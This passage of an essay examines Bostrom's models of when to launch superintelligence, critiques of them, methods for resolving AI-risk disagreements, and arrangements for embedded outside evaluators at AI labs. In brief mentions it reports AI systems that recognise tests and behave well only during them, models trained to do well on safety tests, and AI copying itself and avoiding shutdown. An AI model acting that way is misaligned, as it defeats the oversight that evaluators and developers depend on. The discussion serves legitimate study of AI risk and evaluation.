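The 97% figure also depends on the assumption that a launch that doesn't kill everyone will certainly bring the 1,400 years. If it had only a 1% chance of doing so and otherwise left people with their usual 40, their life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 25%. Someone who doubts that a successful launch would bring such long lives can therefore reject the 97% figure without holding any unusual moral opinion.

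### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait for AI to become safer. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion each year. If the launch happens after t years, people alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. In the second part, e^(−m₀t) is the share of them still alive at the launch, 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that it succeeds, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years they can expect to live after a success. The rate of safety progress is r, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year.

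Finding the t that gives the longest life leads to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, a person who would accept a 97% risk when the alternative was never building advanced AI should wait until the risk is below 19%.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5% of people in the model die in that time, so the wait isn't worthwhile. If it falls by 99% a year, almost all of the risk is gone within months, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits make sense at rates in between, where each further year still removes a worthwhile amount of risk.

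The 2.5% annual death rate in that example is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom chose it because people who face a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year live another 40 years on average. But only about 0.76% of people die in a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and their death rates will rise later. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but overstates deaths more than three times over in the first years of a delay, which matter most in deciding when to launch. The table shows the rule with both rates, for a starting risk of 20%.

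| Yearly fall in risk | Launch below (2.5% die each year) | Wait | Launch below (0.76% die each year) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 39% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 6% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 1.0% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.3% | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 0.1% | 1.1 years |

The correction adds less than two years when progress is fast, but lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years when progress is moderate. Eleven years is a slight overestimate because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the wait would still be about a decade. The 97% limit doesn't change, since it depends only on the total number of years people have left.

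Bostrom tested something similar in a more elaborate model, where the death rate drops to 0.07% as soon as superintelligence is ready to launch. The best pause became longer, "but not dramatically so". In that model, most safety progress comes early in a pause, and people care less about years in the distant future. Both assumptions limit how long it is worth waiting.

The rule's answer also varies greatly with age. If the risk falls by 10% a year, an 80-year-old who has a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch at any risk below 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they gain nothing from launching this year rather than next and should wait as long as there is any risk left to remove. They would become less patient as they aged. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch,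 and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would move faster. He also notes that delay could become endless if the people in charge are always healthy adults who would personally gain from waiting a few decades, because each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again.

### Slowing down at the end

Other refinements move the launch date earlier or later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in the version Bostrom posted for discussion, tabulates their effects for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. If people discount the future by 3% a year, which makes distant centuries count for little, the wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If people are also somewhat averse to risk, it rises to 8.4 years.

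In a further version, the speed of safety progress changes over time. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it is ready, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress for weeks or months, slower but still rapid progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

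He also adds tests, which a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails four times in five and one with a 5% risk fails one time in 20. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. On average, this does better than any launch date fixed in advance. The tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

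The advice depends on the assumption that this burst of progress will happen. The assumption is reasonable, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from plans for it. But a system much more capable than its predecessors might recognise tests and behave well only during them, as Jacob Coxon said current models can. Researchers could then learn less from the finished system than Bostrom expects.

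Some danger also remains during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of a single AI lab, separates the danger of taking each further step in development from the danger of the abilities the lab has already reached. A pause removes only the first. Another month of safety research benefits the lab if it reduces the danger of future steps by more than the danger from existing abilities during that month. July's attack on Hugging Face illustrates the second danger, because pausing the development of new models would not have stopped agents that already existed. The calculation gets harder if computers improve during the pause, since the lab may then develop faster when it resumes.

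### Wealth instead of longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones worked out how much risk AI would justify if it made people much richer without making them live much longer. He imagined an AI that, each year it runs, raises everyone's consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. He stressed that the risk figures are invented.

American safety rules imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. At that value, a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Running the AI for another year brings a gain of 10%, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with another rise in income. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and people should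 switch the AI off.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra money:

- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- If satisfaction levels off, as in another formula that economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years. They would be 57% richer, and the total risk would be 4%.
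- If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% of consumption from the start, and they should never switch the AI on.

Jones found a large exception when AI also lowers death rates. People may then rationally accept large risks, because longer lives don't lose their appeal as quickly as extra consumption does. His result fits Bostrom's, since in both the case for accepting a high risk of extinction depends on radical advances in medicine. A person who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth has much less reason to accept that risk.

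Models like these are easy to get wrong. Houlden extended Jones's work in a 2024 post, *The AI Dilemma*, and calculated the best length for a pause. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, which had found a local optimum instead of the best answer overall. In the corrected version, pausing was optimal in some cases.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considered how much people should spend on safety if AI will be developed regardless. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of the country's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of output every year on making AI safer is justified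 in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The average across his simulations was above 8%.

Nobody knows how much safety such sums would buy. Jones's central case assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's economic output would remove half of that half. These are guesses, and he found that spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and the money does little. But if the spending did work, people who want cures soon and people who fear extinction would both gain. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, if the risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait shortens from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 3%.

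### Counting people who may never be born

So far only people alive today have counted. This is a person-affecting view, on which the value of a choice depends only on how it affects people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, all the good a choice produces counts, including the lives of people who might never be born.

*A non identity dilemma for person affecting views* gives the main intuition on each side of the debate over whether creating good lives matters morally. If people decide not to create someone who would have had a good life, nobody is worse off, so the decision looks like "a victimless crime". But a future life could contain everything that makes present lives valuable, such as joy, knowledge and love, and it seems strange to give that no weight.

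In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied the impersonal view to delay. He estimated that our supercluster has about 10 trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If humanity eventually settles all of it, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of the total, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least that long.

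The argument also depends on the assumption that humanity is otherwise safe while it waits. Damon Binder dropped that assumption in 2021. In his model, every year of waiting carries some chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, and a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. The best time to launch is when the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work equals the chance of extinction during that year.

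Suppose the other dangers to humanity's survival add up to 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of extinction risk, so a one-point cut in AI risk justifies a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when it reaches about 1%. In Bostrom's model, the same rate of progress gave a launch threshold of 19%, or 6% with the actual death rate. The mathematics is almost identical, and the models differ mainly in that Bostrom's counts individual deaths during the wait as the loss, while this one counts human extinction.

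The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified under each set of assumptions. The figures are approximate and apply when the starting risk is low.

| Whose lives count | Assumption | Cut needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | AI prevents all deaths; 2.5% of people die each year | 2.5 |
| People alive now | AI prevents all deaths; 0.76% die each year | 0.76 |
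| People alive now | AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.076 |
| Everyone who might ever live | Other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | 0.1 |
| Everyone who might ever live | No other dangers | 0.0000001 |

The third and fourth rows give nearly the same result. Two people with opposite views about future generations could therefore support the same delay if one has modest hopes for medicine and the other worries about engineered diseases. They would disagree sharply only if the first came to expect an end to ageing or the second came to think the world was otherwise safe.

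### Would the gamble justify killing most people?

The 97% figure provoked the most objections. One reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom explains that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the second plan monstrous, but the reader added that it is better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have children.

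Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He had built the later models because the simple one leaves out so much. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were the same, and that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

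The first part of this reply is correct about the simple model, but the reader pointed out that the later models can also favour large gambles. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan in the basic timing model is to launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. With the actual death rate, that chance would be about 12%. The second part is weaker than it seems, because launching a superintelligence is also something people do, not just something they allow. The objection shows that life expectancy can't be the only standard for such a decision, but not that longer lives should count for nothing.

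### Children, humanity and consent

The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper measures what would be good for people without accounting for what they want. He expects that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

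He is probably right about many people, and the model shows how odd their refusal would be if they cared only about their own lifespan. Someone with 40 years left would turn down a 1% risk only if they valued the extra 1,360 years at less than five months of ordinary life. More likely, they don't believe they would get the extra years, or they care about something else, and neither would be a mistake.

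People may care about how the timing of an AI launch affects their families. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, since grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. Häggström answers that this still covers only people who are alive. He also cares about future generations, and his wish that they exist is a living person's preference, so even a person-affecting view could give it weight.

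Readers argued with Bostrom about how common such wishes are. One said any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave future generations with debts. Both observations seem true. People may be unwilling to pay high taxes to benefit future generations but still care a great deal whether those generations exist.

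Even modest concern for future generations changes the result considerably. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for more than 800 years.

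Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of speed could reply that patients who die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. The reply has some force, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies choose for everyone, and a vote would include those patients.

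Some readers complained that the paper leaves out other possible futures. A badly controlled AI, or a well-controlled one in the hands of a tyrant, might keep people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would make any gamble less attractive. On the other side, Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

Medicine might also improve a lot without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify more patience. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it. But he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who expects weaker AI to speed up medicine considerably should want a longer wait than his main tables suggest.

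### Is it policy advice?

Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one would be that hurrying follows from a moral view Bostrom only wanted to explore.

Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly. He says near the start that he will count only existing people, and concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". One of his reasons is that real pauses may go wrong. A law might drive development into military programmes, or people might tire of a pause that came too early and refuse a later one that would help more. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead, because this needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor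 catches up.

But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and says without any condition that surgery is the right analogy and Russian roulette the wrong one. A reader who remembers only those phrases will take them as advice. Häggström's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how the paper presents its conclusions, but not a reason to think the calculations are wrong.

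### Why did Bostrom change perspective?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described reducing existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. Readers of his new paper wondered why he had written 45 pages about the interests of people alive today. Some thought he was unsure which moral view was right and wanted to explore another. One suggested egoism might have played a part.

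Bostrom's explanation was that ethics is complicated and that it helps to study one element at a time. He said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. His record partly supports this. In *Astronomical Waste*, published in 2003, he had already written that someone who holds such a view should emphasise speed, and should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 argument is a more detailed version of that one, which appeared in the same paper as the impersonal argument that made him famous.

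1 − 40/1,400 is still 97% even if he wrote the paper because he is getting older and would like to live longer. The assumptions and formulas are all in the paper, so anyone can change the numbers or check the results. For example, one of his tables gives a best wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4 years. The death rate of 2.5% is a more important weakness, and finding it also takes only arithmetic. Both flaws make an early launch look better than it should, so a reader who suspected him of impatience might have looked for them first.

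Häggström also worried about Dario Amodei's motives. He thought Amodei was driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and might use the paper to justify racing ahead. The paper was public by February 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quoted its abstract. In September Amodei instead called for slower progress. His view that extra time is worth more now than in 2023 resembles Bostrom's advice to slow down near the end. Whether or not Amodei got this view from the paper, slowing down is good advice only if researchers can learn enough in the extra time to make up for the people who die waiting.

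## Settling disagreements without settling motives

Anyone can find the mistakes in Nick Bostrom's tables without knowing why he wrote the paper. Most disputes about AI contain no formulas to check, but people have tried other ways to make progress without first agreeing on who is biased. They can break a dispute into its premises, have opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds, or ask each side to state the other's case. When the evidence is inside a company, they can send someone in to inspect it.

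### Breaking a dispute into premises

Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone might disagree about a present fact, a forecast, a cause, the meaning of a word or a value. It helps to know which. They can look up a fact, test a causal claim, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. They have to bargain over values, because no experiment will settle that kind of disagreement.

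Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, had language models do this sorting for the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. The business school INSEAD released the first version as a working paper. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, and works like this:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extract the guest's conclusions (1,943 in all) and the premises behind them. About three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the guest left unstated, which the models fill in.
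2. They label each premise as a present fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different guest, even if the two guests never met, and look for premises that contradict each other.
4. They separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the guests resolved a root.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently, and GPT-4.1 merged their answers. The table compares what guests talked about with what they disagreed about. Definitions make up the small remainder.

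| Type of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Present fact | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. Among the guests as a whole, the dispute over extinction is mainly about whether engineers can design AI to behave as they intend or whether its abilities and failures will emerge in ways nobody foresees, and the dispute over jobs is mainly about whether new technology will keep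 creating work to replace what it destroys.

Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions also contradicted each other more often in the debate about extinction (82% of pairs) than in the debate about jobs (37%). In the other pairs, one person could consistently have held both opinions.

The abstract of the first version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant moral disagreement about either risk. That is roughly true on average, but not for every pair of people. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements concern values. One is whether people hurt by a change need urgent help even if the change benefits people on average. In a third debate, over AI companions, values accounted for about one in three disagreements.

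The method has several limits. One host chose all the guests. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. Claude and GPT-4.1 are products of companies with a stake in the debate. The models can sort only the reasons people give, so a strategic argument would go into the data as if it were the guest's real reason.

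The topic may also explain the small role of values. Guests who argue about whether AI will kill everyone can easily agree that this would be bad. They would probably disagree more about values if someone asked how many deaths from disease they would accept to lower that risk.

Koçak and colleagues explicitly make no claims about why people argue as they do. Their results don't rule out motivated reasoning by anyone, and it may even be easier in forecasts than in claims about facts, because nothing has happened yet to contradict a forecast. But the results do show the two sides which questions to work on.

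### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The institute found the worried experts through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

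The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
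| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates of the risk, but even that change may have had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which were mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, the nonprofit evaluator, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. If one did, the sceptics would become more worried, and if none did, the worried experts would become less so. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

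An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps to explain why even a good crux narrows disagreement so little. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower that estimate to about 6%. If the event doesn't happen, which is more likely, the estimate rises to about 30%, moving this person further from the sceptics.

Worried experts would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from AI systems being found to seek power. AI's economic effects over the next few years, which people often argue about in public, were not a strong crux for either group.

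The groups agreed on a lot despite their different headline numbers. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried expert). The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction or halving the population. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so some sceptics might support the same safety laws as the worried experts.

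### Does a lasting disagreement mean bias?

The sceptics and the worried experts could each summarise the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for their failure to converge. Rosenberg and colleagues list other possible explanations, including motivated reasoning and worldviews that people find hard to put into words. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

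People who start with very different beliefs can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be far apart after eight weeks, especially when so little of the evidence about 2100 will arrive before 2030. Biased people would also stay far apart. Continued disagreement is about equally likely under both explanations, so it is hardly evidence for either.

The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% over a thousand years. Even over that long a period, people protecting a comfortable belief in harmless AI would be unlikely to give such a high estimate. But one of the strongest cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which could reflect sensible trust in people who reason well, or conformity. The project had only 22 participants, and the institute picked them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

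The work appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Koçak and colleagues have since studied podcast transcripts and similarly concluded that the two sides disagree more about forecasts and causes than about morals. The institute has also surveyed experts about AI progress up to 2030. The survey produces predictions that can be checked, but it doesn't bring opponents together.

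Asking the same 22 people again would be a more revealing follow-up. The sceptics said theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is at least close to what they had in mind. If someone says in advance what would change their mind, then finds reasons to ignore it when it happens, that is better evidence of motivated reasoning than their financial interests are.

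### Stating the other side's case

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test of understanding, the ideological Turing test. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a human's. In Caplan's version, a liberal answers questions as a conservative would, and conservative judges try to tell the answers from those of real conservatives.

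Ten sceptics, posing as worried researchers, might explain why a superintelligence could resist being switched off, while ten worried researchers answer the same question sincerely. Suppose that worried judges, who don't know who wrote what, accept eight of the researchers' answers as genuine. If they also accept seven of the sceptics' answers, the sceptics understand the argument they reject, but if they accept only two, the sceptics have probably been attacking a different argument. Worried researchers could then try to pass as people who think a year's delay would lead to too many deaths.

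No trial of this kind on AI appears to have been published. The summaries in the Forecasting Research Institute's project came closest, but participants wrote them openly, so nobody had to tell an imitation from a sincere statement. Participants who understood each other still disagreed, which shows the main limit of the test.

Passing would be good evidence that someone holds a considered position, but not that they are honest. A lobbyist who has spent years rebutting safety campaigners might pass easily. Participants would have to write under supervision, because a language model could produce convincing answers for either side. The organisers would also have to decide whose opinion represents the worried side. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei both fear AI, but neither would accept the other's view of what to do about it.

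### Sending in outsiders

These methods don't help much when only a company has the evidence. In September, for example, outsiders could not check Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development.

By November they had a second opinion from METR. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

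This supports Amodei's claim, but the public can't check it the way it can check Bostrom's arithmetic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason. Readers can't tell which it is, but METR saw the evidence and was free to describe which kinds were missing, so readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

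METR's record gives some grounds for that trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

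*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found alone. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A company eager to impress investors would have rounded up, so the lower public figure better suits a company that would rather not have crossed its warning threshold.

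In both reviews, METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the main conclusion. That may be because the conclusion was right. A harder test will come when an evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees.

### Who controls the reports

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have become more generous. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let the company veto publication, though Anthropic requested only minor changes. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have access like that of staff. The company can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

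Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three test or investigate AI systems, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
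|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and data, interviews with staff | Selected models, training records and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
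| What the evaluator can still disclose | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access they ask for. It can also ask assessors to delay publication.

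Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

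In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need the same access as employees, because dangers like the July attack arise long before a model is finished. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access. An evaluator that insists on full access may get none, which gives the AI developer most of the bargaining power.

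### What would make evaluators independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Personal ties matter as well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

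METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove the ties. Evaluators would be more independent under these conditions:

- A law guarantees their access, as Amodei has proposed, so that the company can't withdraw it after a bad report.
- They choose their own staff and questions, and a public body pays them from a charge on all the companies.
- They can't take a job at the company for some time afterwards. This would partly answer Dave Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired.
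- Someone outside the company rules on disputed redactions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the company's management but still part of the same organisation.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. METR's report illustrates her point. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the people who had seen it were unsure how to put it together, so other scientists might have helped.

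Companies could meet part of this demand by agreeing to release redacted passages after a fixed period. A training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year or two, and outsiders could then check whether the company had been protecting a trade secret or its reputation.
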